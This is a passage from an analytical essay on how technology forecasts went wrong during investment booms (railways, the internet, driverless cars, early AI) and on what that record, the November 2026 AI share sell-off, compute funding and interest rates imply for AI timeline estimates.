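That is weak evidence of a general bias, and the calculation overstates its strength. The internet forecasts and the analysts' forecasts came from the same boom, and counting them as one case raises the figure to 11%. Half of the eight cases also concern AI or driverless cars, so they share ideas and sometimes people. Most importantly, the cases are not a random sample, since most of them are famous because investors or funders were disappointed.

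The cases also leave open whether booms cause optimistic forecasts or optimistic forecasts cause booms by attracting money. Driverless cars offer evidence for both. Carmakers brought their forecast dates forward by about four years during the ten months of heavy investment, which suggests that the boom changed the forecasts. In the bust, opinion may have changed before investment did. By January 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020), who had published dated predictions two years earlier, thought people had accepted that some technologies were further off than most had believed. The best-funded driverless projects did not begin to close until the end of that year.

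### Forecasts made without a boom

To judge whether a boom made a forecast worse, we need to know how inaccurate similar forecasts are in calmer times. Modern transport projects provide a comparison for the railways. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. On average they exceeded actual passenger numbers by 106%, a size error of about 2.1. Road forecasts had little bias, with actual traffic averaging about 10% above the forecast, but half of them missed by more than 20% in either direction.

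By this standard the traffic takers of 1836 did well, and even the forecasts of the 1840s were no worse than those of modern rail planners. The comparison is rough because Flyvbjerg's team counted passengers soon after each line opened, before traffic had time to build up, while the figures for the early railways measure revenue some years later.

Construction costs give a different result. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found that rail projects cost 45% more than estimated on average. The railways of 1836 cost 104% more than estimated, and those of the 1840s between 50 and 100% more. The manias may have made engineers more careless, but the engineers were also building something new.

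Energy experts made the opposite error and overestimated costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of the cost of six technologies against actual costs in 2019. Both the experts and simple formulas that extended past trends underestimated progress in almost every technology, and the experts generally did worse than the formulas. The difference from railways makes sense because an engineer pricing one railway line is likely to overlook some expenses, while the makers of solar panels keep finding cheaper ways to produce millions of them.

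Other researchers have scored forecasts about many technologies, whether or not investors were excited about them. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features that might affect accuracy and found that only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The predicted events were as likely to happen early as late.

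That study drew on about 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A 2012 extension for the US Defense Department extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best.

If ordinary forecasts are too late as often as they are too early, booms could have caused most of the optimism of Simon, Minsky and the makers of driverless cars. But a follow-up study shows how this way of measuring timing hides some of the worst failures.

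*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) analysed 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast succeeded if the event came after 7 to 13 years. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time.

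Mullins also found no overall lean towards early or late dates, but timing errors can be measured only for events that happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts. Expert panels supplied 58 forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 RAND study. Nineteen of these events happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts expected, which makes the experts look pessimistic. Most of the other 39 had apparently still not happened by 2018. No forecast looked more than 36 years ahead, so any of these events predicted in 1964 were at least 18 years overdue. If one counts these failures, the experts were too optimistic about twice as often as they were too pessimistic. The earlier finding by Fye and colleagues probably has the same weakness, since Mullins used tests developed for that series of studies.

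The two studies also differ on what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's data, a third of the events forecast by experts happened, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends. Many of the trend forecasts were about population, which is easier to predict than inventions. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but the experts' success rate was 17%, compared with 21% for a random guess, and the statistical test had only failed to show that they were worse. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, found the results difficult to learn from.

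Some forecasts about computers proved correct despite the excitement of the first AI boom. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* examines 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, during that boom. About 80% of those on computers and communication proved correct, while no other field did better than 50%, so computing seems to have been easier to forecast than most fields.

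### How much error the boom adds

Three comparisons are close enough to put numbers on the extra error. The figures are size errors.

| Forecast | Without a boom | In a boom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rail traffic or revenue | 2.1 | 1.24 (1836), about 1.7 (1840s) |
| Rail construction cost | 0.69 | 0.49 (1836), 0.5 to 0.67 (1840s) |
| Profits of large American companies after five years | 1.26 | About 1.5 |

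Wall Street provides the fairest of the three comparisons, because the same profession forecast profits for the same index both in a boom and outside one. The size error was a factor of 1.5 in the boom and 1.26 outside it, so the boom multiplied the error by about 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the error in the boom was also present outside it. For rail traffic there is no sign of extra error in a boom, and for construction costs the extra error is uncertain.

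Comparing the worst forecast of a boom with the average forecast of a quiet period exaggerates the effect of the boom. A five-year forecast based on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days would have been 10,000 times too high, and nobody has found a typical forecast from a quiet period with an error that large. But that claim is famous because it was so wrong, while the modern rail forecasts come from a large collection that includes unremarkable ones.

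Booms may do more harm by making people trust forecasts than by making the forecasts worse. Investors normally allowed for analysts' optimism but stopped doing so between 1999 and 2001. In 1845, railway investors treated the traffic takers' figures as a minimum. A forecast that is always 26% too high does little damage while its readers allow for the error, but it does a lot once they stop.

### When manias arise

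Even if forecasts for new technologies are often too high, only some technologies set off a mania. To find out why, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took the list from research on long economic cycles, so it includes innovations that nobody speculated in, such as insulin and polyester. They identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

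Uncertainty about how anyone will make money from a technology can help fuel a boom. In the early 1920s investors could bet on radio stations, makers of home receivers or makers of broadcasting equipment, and nobody knew which would profit. When a single company clearly controls a technology, as Bell's company did after the Supreme Court upheld its telephone patents, investors have fewer rival companies to bet on and are less likely to drive up share prices across the industry.

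Investors must also be able to buy shares in a "pure play", Goldfarb and Kirsch's term for a company whose fortunes depend on the technology. They need a persuasive story too, which a public event often sets off. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927, for example, preceded 127 share offerings by aviation companies. Inexperienced investors make a bubble more likely, because they can see that a technology is useful and may assume that its makers will get rich. Goldfarb told Federal News Network about a woman who heard radio in a department store in 1922 and wrote to the *New York Tribune* to ask which share would make money.

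The same electric lighting technology set off a mania in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio, although people in both cities were equally unsure how lighting would make money. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with 12 arc lamps. Newspapers covered the demonstration widely, but the city's business elite financed his company privately and rarely traded the shares. In London, small investors could buy shares in companies using Brush's system. The stock exchange settled trades every two weeks, so a speculator could buy shares and sell them before having to pay. New electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, the shares of the main Brush company in Britain lost £600,000 in value in three days.

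RCA and the internet companies fit all four conditions. The British railways fit less well, because Campbell and Turner found few naive investors among their shareholders. The AI boom of the 1950s and 1960s had no shares to buy, and large companies and private investors paid for most of the work on driverless cars. Forecasts about AI and driverless cars were still too optimistic, so bad forecasts don't require the conditions that produce a mania in share prices.

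### The problem of hindsight

Goldfarb and Kirsch built their theory knowing how each episode ended, and this affects even their definition of a bubble. They call a boom and bust a bubble if it came with an influx of novice investors and an identifiable story. Novices and stories are also two of their four causes of bubbles, so finding both in every bubble is partly a matter of definition. A fairer test of the theory is whether it can explain any sharp rise and fall in prices, which they measure separately.

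Television shows how much room for judgement remains. Kirsch told Federal News Network that many of the usual causes of a bubble were present and television shares rose, but they did not fall enough to count. "For us, it's not a bubble if it doesn't pop," he said. He thought investors had learned from radio, which is plausible but would have been hard to predict. But the book's chapter summary says that he and Goldfarb did find a boom and bust in television, though a milder one than in radio.

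As a precaution, they settled the theory before applying it to 30 more recent technologies. They also discuss cases where it predicted a bubble that never came, and they claim only that the conditions make a bubble more likely. The publicity made a stronger claim. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) states that the four conditions helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance". Even the test on 30 technologies was not a forecast, since the internet bubble had burst long before the test.

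Goldfarb made some forecasts when the book came out in February 2019. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he named machine learning as a bubble that was forming and driverless cars as one application of it. He was right that money would leave driverless cars, as Uber, Ford and GM all gave up their projects within six years. His forecast about machine learning is harder to score. In November 2026, when AI shares were falling, Krugman (2026) judged in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that AI was a bubble, though he was less confident than he had been about housing 20 years earlier. If Krugman is right, the bust came more than seven years after Goldfarb's warning. Goldfarb and Kirsch use a seven-year window to identify bubbles, so by their own measure the warning would be very early.

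The theory also has to predict bubbles better than someone who simply expects one for every major innovation. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two co-authors, covers 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000. Statistical tests on the share prices of the companies behind each innovation found bubbles in about 73% of cases, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). The same companies' shares outperformed the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so a bubble need not mean that early investors lost money.

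Some economists think no theory could identify these episodes in advance. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* presents a model in which rational investors gradually learn how productive a technology is. At first its risks affect only a few companies. If the whole economy adopts it, everyone is exposed to those risks, so investors demand a higher return for bearing them and share prices fall. Afterwards this looks like a burst bubble, although nobody could have predicted it. Data on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005 support the model's predictions. Both technologies did transform the economy, so looking only at successful revolutions would produce the same pattern of rise and fall.

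### Four proposed causes

Incentives are the most popular explanation for optimistic forecasts, but they seem to enlarge errors more often than they cause them. On Wall Street, analysts whose banks were selling a company's shares overestimated its growth by more than other analysts did, but independent analysts were badly wrong too. Modern rail planners may have a similar motive to exaggerate, because a high traffic forecast helps get a project approved. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suspect that some planners deliberately slant their figures. AI researchers also stand to gain from excitement about their field, yet they expected its successes in mathematics to come decades later than they did.

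Another possibility is that most experts are sensible, but the public hears only from the optimists. The early AI researchers fit this fairly well, since Simon's and Minsky's public predictions were much bolder than the answers researchers gave in the 1972 survey. The present AI boom fits too, since company leaders have tended to give dates that were too early, while researchers in large surveys gave dates that were too late. Engineers at big internet companies knew that traffic was not doubling every 100 days but did not say so publicly. Selective publicity cannot explain stock analysts' errors, because the IBES averages include analysts whom no journalist quoted.

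Forecasters may also mistake a short spurt for a lasting trend, as they did with internet traffic and, on a smaller scale, Waymo's rides. The danger is probably in relying on a year or two of data from the middle of a boom, when investment is producing some of the growth. Extending trends is one of the better methods in the studies by Fye, Mullins and Meng, and in AI the usual mistake since 2025 has been to expect a trend to continue when progress was about to speed up. Mistaking a spurt for a trend also doesn't explain the railway forecasts of the 1840s, which assumed no long-term growth and were still too high.

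Rival plans can each rest on a reasonable forecast yet add up to an impossible total. The clearest case is the double counting of coach passengers in the 1840s. Global Crossing made a related mistake when it underestimated how many rivals would lay fibre. An outsider can detect this kind of error by comparing the sum of the plans with an independent estimate of the whole market, even without knowing more about the technology than insiders do.

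Double counting can't explain errors in forecasts that covered a whole market from the start. Forrester made a single estimate of all American online shopping, and the market researchers of the 1980s forecast total sales of AI, so neither could have counted the same customer twice for rival sellers. Both forecasts were still several times too high on the available measures.

Driverless cars show that a forecast can fail even when none of the four causes contributes much. Google had good reasons to want an early date, but even disinterested engineers with years of data could not have counted the rare situations on the road.

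## What the record implies for AI timeline estimates

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing most desk work as well as people do. Adjusting a new timeline for past forecasting errors could move the date in either direction. Many old forecasts came true late, which may lead a cautious reader to add time, but recent forecasts about mathematics came true decades early, which would bring the date closer.

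### Stretching a timeline

The simplest correction is to multiply the remaining time by a stretch factor taken from a past forecast:

stretch factor = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a median estimate of December 2030, four years away, for AI that can do most desk work. The stretch factors below come from real forecasts.

| Past forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Stretch factor | Corrected date |
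| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 29 years | 1.8 years | 0.06 | Early 2027 |
| Researchers, 2016: AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 34 years | 10 years or less | 0.29 or less | Early 2028 or sooner |
| *AI 2027*: developments due a year after publication | 12 months | 18.5 months | 1.5 | Early 2033 |
| Brin, 2012: driverless cars in one mapped area | 5 years | 8.1 years | 1.6 | Mid-2033 |
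| Brin, 2012: large fleets in several cities | 5 years | 12.6 years | 2.5 | Around the start of 2037 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4 | Late 2042 |

The corrected dates are almost 16 years apart. Averaging the factors doesn't help much, because the result depends on which forecasts are included. If Brin's forecast is counted once, using the easier milestone, the geometric mean of the five factors is 0.70, which shortens the four years to 2.8. Leaving out the famous mathematical problem raises the estimate to 5.2 years, and leaving out chess instead lowers it to 1.8.

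The answer therefore depends on the reference class, the past cases that the reader considers similar. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. Much office work is more like driving, where driverless cars had to cope with rare situations that nobody could list in advance, because it lacks clear instructions and checkable answers. This similarity is a reason to prefer stretch factors above 1 when forecasting office work, but it relies on the kind of judgement about the technology that the stretch factor was supposed to replace.

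The method has two other weaknesses. It leaves out events that have still not happened, as Mullins's measure of timing does, and it produces large stretch factors for short forecasts. GM's 2017 forecast of large driverless fleets missed by about two years less than Brin's, but its stretch factor was 3.5, compared with 2.5 for Brin's, because GM had allowed only about two years.

A forecaster may also have already corrected for past errors, in which case the reader would be correcting twice. Even one group's factor can change quickly. *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 had a factor of about 1.5, but by November 2026 the group judged that the real world was five months ahead of its scenario. A speed-up due 24 months after publication had arrived after 19, a factor of 0.8.

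Capability forecasts have missed in both directions, so the record is a better reason to widen the range of a timeline estimate than to shift it earlier or later. If AI seems equally likely to take half as long as forecast, as long as forecast or twice as long, a four-year forecast becomes equal chances of two, four and eight years. The median is still four years, but a plan that works only if AI arrives in exactly four years now has at most a one-in-three chance of working.

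### Whether to discount insiders

Much of the evidence for short timelines comes from the companies that build AI and benefit when people believe in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many people to shorten their timelines that November. METR is independent, but it relied on access that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers.

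Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the report's evidence from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much the latest model had sped up their own work. By October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and others had used them in their own calculations. He later worked out that if even a sevenfold speed-up were real, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that the researchers would agree.

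OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to keep using the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the staff or 30% of the computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The question compared new models with an older one, though, so the total benefit of using AI was probably larger.

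He also thinks that Anthropic's researchers have been running more experiments because they have more computing power. In a model he borrows from another researcher, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. The smaller benefit from AI would add a factor of about 1.11. If the two effects multiply, the total is:

1.24 × 1.11 = 1.38

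That is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli expects the true benefit from AI to be somewhat larger than the survey implies, which would bring the total closer to METR's central estimate of about 2.

However, discounting AI forecasts in recent years has usually made them worse. Large surveys of researchers, who are also insiders, predicted milestones in mathematics decades later than AI reached them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast that was too low.

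But bold forecasts were not always right. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a case for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling, in which AI might have been able to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but that was not enough to reach eight hours.

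How much to discount insiders' claims about AI depends on the kind of claim. Company leaders' launch dates and employees' estimates of their own productivity warrant a large discount, because both have looked too optimistic when checked. Trends in test scores warrant a smaller one, because outsiders can repeat the tests and forecasts of the scores have more often been too low than too high. It is still difficult to infer from high scores how well AI will do ordinary work, and there is much less evidence of how accurately insiders predict this.

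### What a fall in share prices reveals

A market crash could lengthen AI timeline estimates in two ways. Investors may have noticed that the technology is disappointing, in which case the crash is evidence about the technology. A crash can also leave AI companies with less money for computing power, which would slow progress even if investors were wrong about the technology.

How much a fall in AI share prices should change a forecast depends on why prices fell. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will do most desk work within four years, and that a large fall in AI shares has a 20% chance of occurring in a year when progress is on course for that outcome and a 40% chance when progress is stalling. The fall then doubles the odds of a stall, and the forecaster's 50% should drop to 33%. If prices fell for a reason that was equally likely in both cases, the forecast should not change.

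Share prices can fall for many reasons besides a technology's capabilities, as RCA's did while radio kept spreading. A forecaster who treats prices as evidence has to count rises as well as falls. If a fall makes AI look further away, the rise before it should have made AI look closer, and a fall that only undoes the last few months' gains should return the timeline to where it stood a few months earlier.

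Direct measurements of the technology are usually more informative. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the figure had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

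That is striking evidence against a stall, but the fast period had lasted less than a year. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days also began with a real spurt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. He notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

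### What less money would do

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because they find algorithms that use it more efficiently. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If he is right, a shortage of money would slow progress less than it would if progress came mainly from larger training runs.

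But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's experiments explain much of its recent acceleration, if Tadepalli is right about them. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks this effect is probably too small to seriously slow AI that improves itself.

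A funding cut would also take time to work, because companies have already ordered chips and begun construction. British railway companies similarly kept building for years after their shares began to fall in 1845. The example below returns to the invented four-year timeline. It assumes that a third of progress comes from growth in computing power, that the rest comes from better algorithms, and that nothing changes for the first two years. After that, the remaining two years of progress take longer:

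new timeline = 2 + 2 ÷ (speed of progress compared with before)

| After two years | Speed of progress | New timeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power grows half as fast | 5/6 | 4.4 years |
| Computing power stops growing | 2/3 | 5 years |
| Computing power stops growing, and algorithms improve half as fast | 1/3 | 8 years |

The last row shows why the disagreement about experiments matters. If algorithms depend heavily on computing power, a long funding drought could double the timeline. If they don't, even a complete halt in the growth of computing power would add only a year. Forecasters who expect a breakthrough within two years have little reason to change their dates under any of these assumptions.

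A fall in share prices does not necessarily reduce investment. The largest technology companies can keep building with income from their other businesses. Companies that borrow to build data centres are more exposed, so their debt prices may be a better warning of a funding cut than their share prices.

### Autumn 2026

A sell-off in AI stocks in November 2026 provided a test. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report written while markets were still open, says an index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record.

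The main trigger for the selloff seems to have been political. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, notes that voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centres in the midterm elections two days earlier. Investors also worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. But the worry about returns concerns profit and demand, and investors can doubt both without believing that AI has stopped improving. The selloff was therefore weak evidence about AI's capabilities.

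It said more about future computing power. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. If that year's additions would otherwise have doubled total capacity, losing 30% of them would leave 1.7 times the existing capacity instead of twice as much. At the original growth rate, the delay would be:

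ln(2 ÷ 1.7) ÷ ln(2) = 0.23 years, or about three months

A longer pause would cause a longer delay. But a forecaster should not lengthen a timeline separately for the vote against data centres and the fall in share prices, because the fall was largely a response to the vote.

METR published its report on Anthropic on the day shares fell, and the forecasters who changed their dates that month were mostly reacting to the report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Five days after the fall, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. One of their simpler calculations extended the recent pace of progress with no further acceleration and still gave a date before the end of 2027.

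The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change on 13 November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's finding and the speed of progress in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well, because a company can test whether a new idea makes training more efficient without a theory of why it works.

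Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, was more alarmed. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed down.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much less convinced. In a discussion Patel hosted on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They disagreed mainly about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil saw too little evidence that the improvements would continue for long, while Kokotajlo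 expected AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear quickly once it took over the research.

A funding cut would matter less if Kokotajlo is right than if Erdil is. In Kokotajlo's view, AI companies may already have nearly enough computing power, so a crash in 2027 could come too late to change much. In Erdil's view, progress up to 2040 depends on many more years of investment.

These few weeks show that a sharp fall in AI shares need not make forecasters more cautious. We can't tell from them how the fall alone affected opinion, because METR's report pushed opinion the other way on the same day. The forecasters were people who publish their views, not a representative sample. The eighth round of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had closed in May, so its median forecast of 2050 for AGI, conditional on AGI arriving this century, reflects neither the share fall nor METR's report.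 The bust, if this is one, had also barely begun, whereas railway experts were gloomiest about traffic several years after the crash.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new dates moved in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people had not changed their forecasts months earlier, when the AI companies had already described their rate of progress. A large revision after a single report can mean that the report was unusually informative or that the forecaster had ignored earlier evidence.

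### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines partly because nobody knows which companies will profit. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) instead. They argued that these rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them.

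People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for old age. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer higher rates. A standard formula from economics expresses the argument:

r = ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is expected yearly growth in consumption, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer.

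Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If investors became certain that growth would jump to 10% after four years, average growth over the next decade would be 6.8%, and the ten-year real rate should rise to 7.8%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term real rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. They added that anyone who did expect it that soon could try to profit, for instance by borrowing at the low rates. The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on which AI company will win and because the government bond market is very large.

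However, investors could take AI quite seriously without interest rates moving much. If they gave only a 10% chance to the jump in growth, the ten-year rate in the example would rise by about 0.5 points, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move rates. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may also save more, which would push rates down. Investors who expect extinction have little reason to bet on it, since they would have to collect their winnings before it happened.

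Rising interest rates are ambiguous too, especially now that AI companies borrow so much. Lenders could demand higher rates because so many companies want to build data centres, even if no lender expects AI to transform the economy. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expected more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade and considered whether the borrowing would push up interest rates and bankrupt some countries.

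Low interest rates in 2023 were therefore decent evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI, but high rates in 2026 would not show that they had become confident. Neither would show that investors were right. A large market full of professionals can be wrong, as it was in 1929 when it paid 60 times earnings for RCA.

### Habits that would make forecasts more useful

AI timeline estimates are easier to interpret when forecasters specify which milestone they mean. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by an AI timeline, including the time until AI has a certain ability, until it affects the physical world, and until humans can no longer change the outcome. Patel's estimate of 2030 is for AI that matches the best experts in every field, while Erdil's estimate of 2040 is for full automation, so part of the ten-year gap could come from the different definitions. Forecasters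 of driverless cars caused similar confusion by not specifying their milestones.

Timeline forecasts should state their conditions. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance on that assumption, and gives the assumption a 70% chance of holding, the chance of both is 42%. The event's total probability is that 42% plus the chance that it happens despite a slowdown.

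Political conditions may be the hardest to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots developing into agents, but it predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly did not happen. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record of predicting technology may count for less than it used to.

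Readers can test a forecast by working out what it implies. Adding up the railway forecasts of the 1840s would have given an impossible total. Tadepalli's calculation about Anthropic's researchers similarly turns a vague figure into a choice that people can judge. For a revenue forecast, readers can ask who would have to pay and what they would stop buying.

**Timelines are more useful with probabilities and near-term predictions.** Collections of recorded forecasts can be quite reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. A timeline that ends in 2040 needs nearer predictions so that people can learn from it sooner. Erdil, for example, said he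 expected that by the end of 2027 AI would beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Adding probabilities would have made these predictions more useful.

Before the next market fall, a forecaster could write down two AI timelines, one assuming that AI investment halves and one assuming that it keeps growing. Only the timeline whose assumption came true could be scored, but having both on record would make it harder to invent an explanation after prices had moved. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that conditional questions of this kind remain a challenge.
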